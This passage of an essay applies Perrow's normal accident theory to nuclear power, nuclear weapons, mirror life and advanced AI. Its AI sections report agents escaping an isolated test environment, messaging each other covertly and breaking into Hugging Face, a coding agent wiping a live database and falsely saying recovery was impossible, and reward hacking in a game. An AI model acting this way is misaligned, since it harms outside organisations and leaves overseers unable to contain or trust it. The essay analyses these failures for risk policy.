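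That comparison doesn't show whether the shutdown was a mistake, because closing reactors couldn't save anyone who had already died in the evacuation. The benefit of the shutdown was a lower chance of another accident. At Rose and Sweeting's central rate, running about 50 reactors for four years (200 reactor-years) would have carried roughly a 5 per cent chance of a core melt. If that accident had killed 2,314 people, Ritchie's figure for Fukushima, the shutdown saved about 125 lives on average. To save 4,600 lives, it would have had to prevent two such accidents in four years.

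Japan's risk was probably above the world average in 2011, since the country had just learned that its regulators had not required adequate protection against tsunamis. Shutting the reactors for a few months to check every site was therefore a reasonable precaution. Keeping most of them shut for four years is much harder to justify on these figures, though the figures leave out contaminated land and the fear of people who had just watched three reactors melt down.

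The estimate of 4,600 deaths is uncertain too. It assumes that people in small towns and villages responded to prices as people in the large cities did. It covers only deaths linked to prices and cold, not any caused by the extra smoke. The government could have prevented some of the deaths by subsidising heating, which would have moved the cost from poor households to taxpayers. The journal version of the study, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (2021), kept the finding about cold weather, but its abstract dropped the claim that the shutdown had killed more people than the accident.

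Perrow had counted on solar power and safe coal plants as substitutes, but neither was ready when Germany and Japan needed it. Solar power became cheap only about thirty years after he wrote. A country that closed its reactors today would have better substitutes than Germany had in 2011, especially if it could store electricity or import it from a sunnier or windier place.

### Countries that changed their minds

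Many governments have revised their decisions to leave nuclear power. Italy closed its plants after a referendum in 1987, the year after Chernobyl, and voters rejected a return after Fukushima. In September 2026 the Italian Senate approved a return by 81 votes to 51, according to nuclear-news' *40 years after Chernobyl, Italy greenlights a return to nuclear energy* (2026). The law gives the government a year to write rules on licensing, safety, waste and sites, and any new reactor is years away.

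Taiwan changed course much sooner. It shut down its last reactor in 2025 under its "nuclear-free homeland" policy, and a majority of voters chose to drop that policy in November 2026. Nuclear-news reported that the plant could restart within two years (*Taiwan votes to end ‘nuclear-free homeland’ policy and reopen door to nuclear*, 2026).

Belgium has repealed its 2003 law phasing out nuclear power, and Denmark is studying whether to end its forty-year-old ban. Spain still planned to close its reactors, which supply about a fifth of its electricity, until pro-nuclear conservative parties won the November 2026 election. Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026) cautions that energy did not decide that election, since voters were also angry about housing and inflation.

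These countries returned to nuclear power because the war in Ukraine had made imported gas expensive and unreliable, governments had promised to cut carbon emissions, and data centres and electric cars were raising demand for electricity. Nuclear power moved up on Perrow's chart because the alternatives had become more expensive, not because reactors had suddenly become much safer. Several countries moved it out of the region marked "abandon".

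Armenia closed its only nuclear plant in 1989, after an earthquake had killed about 25,000 people elsewhere in the country. Neighbouring states then blockaded Armenia during a war, and many households had electricity for only an hour or two a day. The government restarted one of the plant's two reactors in 1995.

The Swiss parliament lifted its ban on new reactors in June 2026, but Michel (2026), in *Switzerland Can Build Nuclear Power Plants Again*, reports that the largest utilities have no plans to build any. Axpo, which operates the Beznau plant, says the financial risk is too great for a single company unless the state takes it over. No new Swiss plant is likely to open before 2045. High building costs may therefore keep a country out of nuclear power even after it lifts a ban.

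Other refusals have lasted. Austria finished building a nuclear plant at Zwentendorf in the 1970s, but 50.5 per cent of voters rejected it in a 1978 referendum and it never started up. Austria has plenty of hydropower and can import electricity, some of it from its neighbours' reactors. Lithuania closed its last reactor in 2009 as a condition of joining the European Union. Germany has also completed its exit from nuclear power, although its government has publicly regretted the decision. Workers have been dismantling the plants, which makes the decision harder to reverse every year.

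### The treaty banning nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons were the other technology Perrow wanted to abandon. In July 2017, 122 countries voted at a United Nations conference for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in January 2021. Its members may not develop, test, produce, acquire, possess, stockpile, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, as UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026) sets out. They also may not host another country's nuclear weapons, and they must help victims of nuclear use and testing and clean up contaminated land.

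The treaty had 75 members by December 2026, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it. None of the nine countries with nuclear weapons has joined, and all nine stayed away from the treaty's first review conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. NATO members and other countries that rely on American protection, such as Japan and South Korea, have also refused to join.

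So far the treaty has not reduced any country's arsenal. The nine countries had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, nearly 90 per cent of them American or Russian, and in March 2026 France announced that it would add to its 290 (The Korea Herald's *'Looming' risk of nuclear arms race, UN proliferation meeting hears*). The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026, leaving the two countries without binding limits for the first time since 1972. At the review conference, the members asked the nuclear powers to keep their weapons under human control, which in Perrow's terms is a request for restriction until abandonment is achieved.

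Supporters of the treaty hope that it will gradually make nuclear weapons disreputable, as earlier treaties did with chemical weapons and landmines. That may take decades and requires public opinion to influence governments such as Russia's and North Korea's.

The main obstacle to giving up nuclear weapons is disagreement about whether they prevent attacks. Governments that keep them believe that the threat of retaliation deters attackers, so giving them up would make a country less safe. The ban treaty's members called this belief a "fallacy" in their closing declaration, quoted in Jiji Press' *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration*. Whether nuclear weapons belong at the top of Perrow's chart, among the technologies to tolerate, or at the bottom, among those to abandon, depends on whether deterrence works.

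History can't easily settle the disagreement. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but by the 3/n rule, 81 years without a nuclear attack are still consistent with a risk of up to about 3.7 per cent a year, which would mean an 85 per cent chance of an attack in the next fifty years. People who trust deterrence take the record as proof that it works, but the peace between the great powers may also have had other causes, such as trade, alliances and the memory of two world wars.

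Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances about its borders, and Russia invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. This is weaker evidence that disarming is dangerous than many people claim, because Moscow had kept control of the launch codes and Ukraine might not have been able to use the weapons. Still, few governments that have watched the war will see written assurances as a good substitute for a deterrent.

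Countries that agreed to disarm together would avoid some of the danger of disarming alone, but only if each could check on the others. Inspectors can find a reactor or a uranium enrichment plant much more easily than a few warheads in a warehouse. Ten hidden warheads would make little difference while Russia and the United States have thousands each, but they could give a country enormous power if everyone else had none. Verification therefore has to improve as arsenals shrink.

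Even a perfectly verified agreement to abolish nuclear weapons would leave people who know how to build them. In *A World without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), the economist Thomas Schelling warned that governments would make plans to rebuild their arsenals quickly in a crisis, and that each might feel pressure to rebuild first.

### South Africa's six bombs

South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them up. It had finished six bombs by the end of the 1980s and was working on a seventh. F. W. de Klerk, who became president in 1989, ordered officials to dismantle the bombs. South Africa joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 as a country without nuclear weapons, but de Klerk did not reveal the programme to the public until March 1993.

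By the time South Africa gave up its nuclear bombs, they had lost most of their purpose. The white minority government had built them partly out of fear of Soviet and Cuban forces in southern Africa, but Cuban troops were leaving Angola and the Cold War was ending. Giving up the bombs also helped the country escape its isolation. Some critics suspect that de Klerk's government did not want a future Black-led government to inherit them.

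South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons because they had become less useful, and accidents had little to do with the decision. This fits Perrow's chart, on which the case for abandoning a technology grows stronger as alternatives become easier to adopt. South Africa shows that a government can dismantle an entire working arsenal, but its example is much less helpful for persuading India or Pakistan, because each still faces a nuclear-armed rival.

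South Africa's case also offers some encouragement about verification. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency compared the remaining uranium with years of operating records from the enrichment plant and eventually accepted that South Africa had declared it all. The programme was small and the government wanted the inspectors to succeed. Inspectors would have neither advantage in Russia or North Korea today. South Africa also kept its highly enriched uranium, which could be used to make new bombs.

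### The gene-splicing pause of 1974

Biologists have tried to hold back a technology at a much earlier stage. In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA. They were most worried about giving bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and about inserting DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals. Nobody knew what would happen if such bacteria infected people.

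As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the pause, though no law required them to. The technique was about two years old, relatively few laboratories could use it, and many of their leaders knew one another. The scientists also expected the pause to be short.

About 150 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines, which shaped the rules that the National Institutes of Health issued the following year (Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life*, 2025). Experiments suspected of being more dangerous needed stronger containment. Scientists used sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside them.

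To test one of the original fears, government researchers then put the DNA of a virus that causes tumours in mice into weakened bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself. Results like this helped persuade officials to relax the rules from the late 1970s, and in 1982 American regulators approved human insulin made by genetically altered bacteria.

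The pause bought time, but it is weak evidence that scientists can abandon a technology, because most of those involved never intended to give this one up. The scientists who wanted to do the experiments also decided when to resume them, and the organisers kept biological weapons and broader ethical questions off the agenda. Some members of the public objected to leaving these decisions to scientists. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for several months while a committee of residents studied them.

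If the pause had become permanent, diabetics might have relied on insulin from pigs and cattle for much longer. Nobody in 1974 could have proved that the benefits would be so large or the dangers so small. Wildavsky's fear that refusing a technology destroys benefits nobody can yet see was justified in this case.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024 a group of biologists writing in *Science* asked for a stricter and longer-lasting refusal. They urged researchers not to create "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in all known living things. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Life on Earth builds its proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and uses right-handed sugars in its DNA. A mirror bacterium would use right-handed amino acids and left-handed sugars.

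The danger comes from the way living things recognise one another by shape. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains the reasoning, which has several steps:

1. Viruses that infect ordinary bacteria and microbes that eat them might fail to attack mirror bacteria.
2. Immune systems in people, animals and plants would probably struggle to detect or destroy them.
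3. A single species of mirror bacterium might therefore cause fatal infections in many kinds of host.
4. Most existing antibiotics would have little or no effect, and mirror-image antibiotics would work poorly without help from the immune system.

Mirror bacteria would find less food than ordinary ones, because many nutrients would have the wrong handedness for them. That might keep them from spreading, but they could still use nutrients that have no handedness, and scientists could engineer them to use others.

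Much of this argument extrapolates from experiments with individual molecules. Nobody can confirm how mirror bacteria would behave in a forest or a human body without making them. With recombinant DNA, researchers could test their fears on weakened bacteria and a few mice in a sealed room. A mirror bacterium that escaped from a similar test might be impossible to contain. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, warn that containment could become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds.

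Even good laboratories have accidents. The last person known to have died of smallpox, Janet Parker, caught it in 1978 while working at a British medical school where another department studied the virus. Doctors contained the outbreak because they could trace her contacts and vaccinate them, but there is no vaccine against a mirror bacterium.

The case for refusing to build mirror organisms is stronger than the case for refusing nuclear power was in 1984. Nobody can put a reliable probability on disaster, the worst outcome is intolerable, and established biology makes it plausible. These are roughly the conditions Gardiner and Resnik set. Society would also give up very little, because chemists can already make useful mirror-image molecules without mirror organisms. Etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients, consists almost entirely of right-handed amino acids, and more than 20 approved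 medicines contain at least one.

Several of the scientists who signed the warning had once hoped to create mirror life themselves but changed their minds. According to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*, they don't believe anyone is now actively trying to make mirror bacteria. But Kalra and colleagues note that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a mirror cell, and they expect that some scientists may pursue it despite the danger.

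According to the warning, mirror bacteria were at least a decade away. In 2026 researchers at the University of Minnesota reported a synthetic cell, nicknamed SpudCell, that could copy its genome, grow and divide for a few generations. It was made of ordinary molecules and was not fully alive, but some of the skills used to make it would also help someone build a mirror cell.

UNESCO's bioethics committee has called for a worldwide moratorium on creating mirror organisms, but no binding global ban exists. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) classed their creation as dangerous research that federal money may not support. Scientists who fail to recognise and report such work can lose access to federal life-science funding for up to five years. But the policy only encourages institutions without federal funding to adopt similar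 oversight, and it acknowledges that stopping everyone would require a new law.

Scientists also disagree about where a ban should begin. The ribosome is the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome could make valuable mirror proteins cheaply, but building one would also be a large step towards a mirror cell. WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) notes that some scientists therefore want to stop there. Drawing the line earlier may deny patients useful drugs, but drawing it later will leave a careless or malicious group with less work to do to build a mirror cell.

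Racing a foreign rival to make mirror bacteria makes little sense. Having them would not protect a country from a rival's, and releasing them would probably harm the country that did it. Kalra and colleagues therefore recommend that the United States promise not to make them, even if it suspects that another country is doing so. They also advise against secrecy, which could persuade rivals that a weapon is possible. The remaining danger is that a government or group might wrongly believe it could control such a weapon.

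### Why some refusals last

The table compares these cases and also includes CFCs, which damage the ozone layer. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to cut CFC production and later decided to end nearly all of it.

| Technology | Who had to hold back | Could others detect a breach? | Substitute | Already in use? | Result by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | A small number of manufacturers | Yes, from the air | Good | Yes | Mostly held |
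| Nuclear power | Each country separately | Very easily | Mixed | Yes | Some exits held, many reversed |
| South African bombs | One government | Yes, with its help | Better security | Yes | Held |
| Nuclear weapons worldwide | Nine governments | Hard for small stocks | Disputed | Yes | Never achieved |
| Gene splicing | Several dozen laboratories | Partly | Few | Barely | Scientists ended the pause after seven months |
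| Mirror bacteria | A few laboratories, more in future | Hard | Good | No | Held so far |

There are only six cases, and several of the conditions tend to occur together, so nobody can work out exactly how much each condition matters. The list is also biased towards technologies that people built or argued about publicly, because a laboratory that quietly dropped a dangerous idea would leave no record.

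The quality of the substitute seems to matter most. Manufacturers could replace CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans at a bearable cost, and South Africa no longer needed its bombs. Armenia had nothing to replace its reactor with, so it restarted the reactor after six years. Elsewhere in Europe, support for leaving nuclear power weakened when gas became expensive, without new evidence that reactors were safe. A decision to abandon a technology while fuel is cheap can therefore fail later, even if no one breaks the rules.

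Detection matters most when a party could gain by cheating. Nobody can secretly run a nuclear power station for long, but biological weapons are much easier to hide. The 1972 treaty that banned them had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union joined it and then built the largest biological weapons programme in history. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia admitted the truth only in 1992.

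CFCs show how much good monitoring can achieve. In 2018 scientists reported that the amount of one banned CFC in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have. Others traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, where the authorities then took action against illegal producers, and emissions soon dropped. No comparable monitoring could detect someone trying to make a mirror bacterium in an ordinary laboratory.

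Having few participants makes agreement easier but doesn't guarantee it. Only nine governments have nuclear weapons, far fewer than the companies that used CFCs, yet they can't agree to give the weapons up because each believes it would lose something important. The number of participants can also grow. Very few laboratories could attempt a mirror cell today, but cheaper equipment and better methods will probably let more try, so a refusal that depends on a small circle of experts may not last.

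Refusing a technology is also easier before it exists, because no company, workforce or army depends on it, but that is when people know least about its dangers and benefits. David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that a society can easily change a technology while it is new but doesn't yet know what to change, and that by the time the harm is clear, change has become slow and expensive. Germany had decades of evidence about its reactors but paid heavily to close them. The scientists of 1974 could stop almost at once, but the dangers they feared most did not appear.

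## Whether advanced AI fits Perrow's theory

Whether Perrow's theory applies to advanced AI is worth asking early, while the technology is still new enough for governments and companies to shape. Most advanced AI systems contain a large language model, a program that learns from huge quantities of text and produces text or computer code in response to requests. Engineers train the model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs are useful, rather than writing its rules by hand. Nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the model will do in a new situation.

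### How the theory reached AI

Maas (2018), in *Regulating for 'normal AI accidents'*, argued that many uses of AI might be even more prone to normal accidents than nuclear power or aviation. He found both of Perrow's properties in them. AI systems are complex because they are opaque, so when one fails, engineers may not know whether to blame a faulty sensor, bad training data or an attack. They are tightly coupled because they are fast, especially in financial trading, computer security and war. Developers also have aims besides safety, and competition pushes them to deploy early. Maas added that people may not recognise a near-accident in an opaque system, so they could fail to learn from it.

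Maas made exceptions. A court that consults a biased program before sentencing may do serious wrong, but it works slowly enough for someone to check the program's advice. In medicine and transport, everyone involved has a reason to share safety lessons. Maas also thought AI was easier to reconfigure than a nuclear plant. This concession is important because operators cannot stop radioactive decay from heating a shut-down reactor, whereas a company usually chooses how much an AI system may do without human approval.

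In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) designed ratings that a company could work out before an accident. The ratings cover how soon an output takes effect, how well people can observe the system, how often they look at it, and how easily they can correct it. The company could then read the risk of a system accident from a grid adapted from Perrow's chart.

| Coupling | Linear interactions | Moderate | Complex |
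|---|---|---|---|
| **High** | Medium | High | Catastrophic |
| **Medium** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Low** | Low | Low | Medium |

The ratings are more definite than Perrow's chart but still depend on judgement. Williams and Yampolskiy estimated that a robot vacuum cleaner's movements could do a few hundred dollars of damage at worst, but a similar robot caught the hair of someone asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to help free them. Another part of the scheme uses a system's energy to estimate how much harm it could do, and counts computers as low-energy. A system that acts only on other computers therefore can't score above moderate damage, which looks too low if it can break into a hospital's network.

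Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, classed existing AI as complex but still loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another. They expected this to change. They added two properties to Perrow's: availability, since far more people can run a model than build a reactor, and incompleteness, since models work only up to a certain accuracy and may fail on unfamiliar material. They also pointed out that a faster system makes more errors in the same time. At an error rate of 1%, a clerk who decides 50 cases a day makes one mistake every two days, while a program that decides 100,000 cases a day makes 1,000 mistakes daily.

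Bianchi and colleagues wrote that abandoning AI "is not an option" because future economic development depends on it. Their argument leaves out the comparison of costs that Perrow's chart requires. It also treats AI as one technology, although a society could give up one kind of AI system and keep the others.

### The organisations that build and use AI

At about the same time, Dietterich (2018) applied high reliability theory to AI. In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, he argued that in dangerous settings people and AI systems must together form a high reliability organisation, and that nobody should deploy AI where the surrounding organisation can't be reliable. South Wales Police had used face recognition at 15 public events, where it led them to 234 wanted people but raised 2,451 false alarms, more than ten for every correct match. A colleague can check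 each alarm at an event, but an officer confronting someone who may be armed has no time for that, so Dietterich doubted that face recognition belonged in body cameras. He had used high reliability theory to reach a policy similar to Perrow's, but applied it to one use at a time.

Hendrycks and colleagues (2023), in *Organizational Risks*, focused on the developers of AI rather than its users. They argued that AI companies understand their technology far less well than reactor engineers understand theirs, and should concentrate on keeping accidents from becoming catastrophes. They used the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger* to show that disasters happen even without competition between rivals. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, stressed that NASA's launch schedule had put pressure on its managers. On either reading, ending the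 competition between AI companies would not be enough to make those companies safe.

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies could drift into accepting warning signs, as NASA did in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*. They point to pressure to release products, confidence drawn from earlier releases, safety findings that don't reach decision-makers, and companies that largely check themselves, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX. They admit that their evidence, such as resignations by safety researchers and revised safety policies, would look much the same if the companies were learning from experience. As a partial test, they propose looking at whether a company revises its policies when new safety evidence arrives, which would suggest learning, or when a competitor acts, which would suggest drift.

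Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people knew about the hazards behind the famous disasters but organisations failed to act, much as Hopkins said of Three Mile Island. They still accept Perrow's point that a system can do harm without a broken part. For example, one American health programme used software that measured how ill patients were by their past costs. Less had been spent on Black patients for equivalent conditions, so the software underestimated their needs. Checking how well it predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

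*Machine Failing* (2024) connects military accidents with flaws even earlier in the process, in how armed forces acquire and develop software. If these organisational explanations are right, AI accidents are more preventable than Perrow's theory implies, and the case for abandonment depends more on whether companies and governments will reform.

### Three cases on Perrow's chart

Different AI systems belong in different places on the chart. The last row of this table applies Williams and Yampolskiy's grid. It treats all three cases as complex because the models are opaque, and the coupling levels are judgements.

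| | Chatbot with no tools | Many agents on live networks | AI systems doing AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coupled to** | Its readers | Other agents and outside computers | Code, training data, tests and later models |
| **How fast a failure spreads** | As fast as people act on the answers | Seconds to days | Usually weeks or months |
| **Who could interrupt it** | Readers and the company | The company, if it notices in time | Researchers, if they still understand the work |
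| **Coupling** | Low | High | Medium, and probably rising |
| **Risk of a system accident** | Medium | Catastrophic | High |

A chatbot with no tools can only produce text, so nothing happens until somebody acts on it. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". An officer who read Arabic could have prevented the arrest by checking the original post. People create tight coupling when they act on a program's output without checking it. Many users may also follow the same bad advice before anyone notices a pattern. But they can usually ask someone else, and the company can withdraw the model, so in Perrow's terms this kind of chatbot is closer to a university than to a reactor.

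An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running programs or changing files, and can work through many steps without help. When agents share a job, one agent's output becomes another's input. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) observes that agents typically accept flawed input that a human colleague might question. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites a study by Barrak of teams with a planner, an executor and a critic. In that study, a bad initial plan was the best predictor of failure, and later agents corrected only a small fraction of earlier errors. If ten agents in a chain each get their step right 98 per cent of the time and none corrects another, the chain succeeds about 82 per cent of the time.

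Many of these are component failure accidents in Perrow's terms, because one error passes down the line. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (2025) hypothesizes that interactions between agents can also cause failures, even when each agent behaves well by itself. There is some evidence that the way agents are arranged matters as well as the agents themselves. According to *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026), Cemri and colleagues examined over 1,600 records of agent teams at work, identified 14 kinds of failure, and concluded that better models alone would not remove them all. A live network adds connections that the designers don't control. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) applies Perrow's term to an attack by agents that July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

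People may be too slow to interrupt AI agents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* reports about 17,600 recovered actions from that attack over roughly four and a half days. One person reviewing them all in that time, without sleep, would have had about 22 seconds for each.

Requiring a person to approve every action may not help either. Military Times' *The military’s fabled ‘human in the loop’ for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes the Therac-25, a 1980s radiation machine that stopped so often, with such unhelpful error messages, that operators got used to pressing a key to continue. Its software faults led to six overdoses, three of them fatal. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists late detection, and response plans that exist only on paper, among the weaknesses in handling AI incidents.

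Limits set in advance don't depend on a quick human response. For risks that arise from complex interactions, *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) recommends Leveson's method, which works backwards from the outcome it is meant to prevent. An engineer can block AI agents from deleting a live database without foreseeing everything that might lead them to try.

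In the research case, AI systems write code for new models, produce training material and grade the answers of models in training. Bianchi and colleagues noted in 2023 that some developers already used one model's output as the reward for training another. An error can therefore pass into the next model, which may help to train the one after it. Errors spread slowly this way, because training a large model takes weeks or months, but they may be hard to see. If the system that writes the tests has the same blind spots as the model it tests, a good score may be as misleading as the light at Three Mile Island, which showed only that the command to close the valve had been sent.

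Hendrycks and colleagues describe a small accident of this kind at OpenAI in 2019. A coding mistake reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the answers people liked least. According to OpenAI, this would normally have produced gibberish, but the mistake also reversed a penalty that affected how natural the text was. Together, the two reversals produced fluent, sexually explicit text, and nobody stopped the training overnight. The accident did little harm because the model was still in the laboratory.

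Researchers can stop work on their own computers more easily than a company can stop agents running on other people's. But if AI systems ran each stage of the research without waiting for people, many more steps would happen overnight. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the danger as a gap between what AI systems can do and people's ability to control them, but concede that there is no agreed way to measure either. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are more confident in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they expect the effects of AI to unfold over decades, with people and organisations mostly in control. If they are right, AI research will keep much of the slack it has now.

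### AI has no fence around it

Perrow could say where a reactor system ended and who the bystanders were, because a reactor has a fence, an operator and neighbours. This is harder for an AI model, which is a set of files that can run wherever there are suitable computers. Mogull (2026), in *Downwind of the Labs*, compares recent AI "escapes" to industrial accidents that spread into the surrounding community. Perrow wanted to move chemical plants away from cities because distance protects people from a gas leak, but distance gives little protection on the internet.

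Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a leaked model could be copied far beyond its developer's control and be nearly impossible to recall. This strengthens the case for never building or releasing a model that could cause a catastrophe, since third-party victims could be anywhere. But abandonment would be less useful as a remedy afterwards, because a government can't shut down thousands of hidden copies the way Germany shut down its reactors.

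### One model in many places

Suppose 1,000 hospitals each use an AI system with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any given day. If the systems fail independently, about one hospital a day has a failure, and others can take its patients. If the systems all run the same model and they fail only because of a shared flaw, all 1,000 fail together about once every three years. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw could cause a national disaster.

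Reactors of the same design also share defects, but they rarely all fail on the same day. Correlated failure therefore increases AI's catastrophic potential, which strengthens the case for abandoning it. It also suggests the less drastic remedy of using different models, which Maas and Dietterich both recommended. A shared model also has a safety advantage, because its developer can sometimes correct a flaw everywhere at once.

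Adding copies of one model protects against fewer errors than adding different models. *The Six Sigma Agent* proposes making a system reliable through redundancy and agreement between agents. If five agents each give the same wrong answer on 5 per cent of tasks, independently of one another, a majority will be wrong on only about 0.1 per cent of tasks. But if all five make the same mistake on the same 1 per cent of tasks, the majority will be wrong on at least those tasks, however many copies vote. Even models from different companies may make the same mistakes, because they learn from much of the same text.

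### When a system pursues the wrong goal

In Perrow's theory, accidents happen because faults combine by chance. An AI system can also do harm by being good at something its developers didn't mean to reward. Williams and Yampolskiy describe a program, trained in 2018 to get a high score in a video game, that made a series of seemingly random moves and exploited a bug. Its score rose sharply although it had stopped progressing through the game. This didn't require a chance combination of failures, because training strengthens whatever earns the reward, while a reactor has no similar process pushing it toward a meltdown.

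Suppose an AI system has to get past three safeguards to do serious damage, and each fails in 1 per cent of attempts. If the safeguards fail independently and only by chance, all three will fail together once in a million attempts. But an agent that can keep trying each safeguard until it gets through, without losing its progress, will need only 300 attempts on average. Loosening the coupling may not help much either, because a delay that gives people time to notice a problem also gives the agent time to try again.

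Some writers think this puts too much emphasis on the machine's goals. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, calls that incident more a systems problem than a problem of alignment, the effort to make AI pursue the goals people intend. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum* on AIhub, argue that what looks like a machine's decision reflects the objectives and permissions people gave it. They are right about who is responsible, and a company can take away a dangerous permission without knowing what an agent is pursuing. But the people who choose an objective may not foresee what a system will learn from it.

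Unintended goals in today's weaker systems do little to support abandonment, because they are defects that researchers may learn to find and correct. Williams and Yampolskiy advise companies to guard against such systems as they would against a weak human adversary. The case for abandonment is stronger for a superintelligence, which might find gaps in safeguards that no person had noticed, but that case rests on an argument about capability and goals that Perrow never made. Sienicki and Sienicki add that each step from a misdirected system to human extinction needs its own evidence, including evidence for why people could not intervene or recover.

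### Testing and undoing

Developers can run copies of an AI model through a million tests, without the harm that repeated reactor meltdowns would cause. They can also go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. Both advantages weaken the case for abandoning AI, because people can learn from failures that hurt nobody.

A million tests without a certain failure rule out only rates higher than about three in a million, by the 3/n rule. A service that answers 100 million requests a day could still have about 300 such failures daily. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go extremely well. Researchers found a flaw in it that let amateurs beat it consistently. Ordinary games had not revealed the flaw because nobody had been trying to exploit it.

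Going back to an earlier version of the software doesn't always undo the damage it has done. The Stack's *You can restart an AI agent. Can you undo what it did?* describes an experiment by the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin in July 2025. A coding agent from Replit wiped a live database when it was supposed to make no changes, and generated fake records. Lemkin later restored the data, although the agent had reported that this was impossible. But a backup can't make a published secret private again or bring back someone who died when a hospital's computers failed. Rollback therefore weakens the case for abandonment most for systems whose actions are easy to reverse, and hardly at all for agents that can do lasting harm outside the company.

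It also works only if somebody is willing to use it. Barkett and colleagues want companies to widen a release in stages, with positive evidence of safety before each stage, and to let people who don't report to the product team halt the release. AI systems build up even more operating experience than airliners, but their designs change much faster. A company may replace a model within months, and the lessons from its failures may not apply to the next one.

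## What the AI incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers. Three of these incidents have detailed public accounts, so Perrow's theory can be compared with real AI accidents.

An incident was a system accident or a component failure accident depending on how its failures combined. Whether it was a managerial failure is a separate judgement, which depends on what the people in charge could reasonably have prevented. Under Perrow's 1984 definition, an incident can be both a system accident and a managerial failure, but his narrower 2012 definition excludes preventable accidents.

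### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software, using a set of 898 tasks called ExploitGym. It had switched off some safeguards to measure everything the models could do, and relied on an isolated computing environment to contain them. The agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. On 19 July agents also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

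OpenAI had several earlier chances to step in, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed out.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission | One team saw this, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much it mattered |
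| 27 June | A security alert came from ExploitGym agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | Agents had taken control of a shared software service, which then failed | Staff rebuilt the service, and testing resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attack had affected its own data |
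| 19–20 July | A new alert led staff to credentials stolen from Hugging Face | They stopped the test and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face had meanwhile caught and contained the attack without knowing whose agents were responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Much of this looks like a system accident. OpenAI blamed a "rare and unexpected confluence of events" in which some tasks were impossible, the agents kept working on them for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their goals. The agents were supposed to work separately, but the software service they all used connected them in a way nobody had planned. The oil and the engine room on Perrow's tanker were similarly connected.

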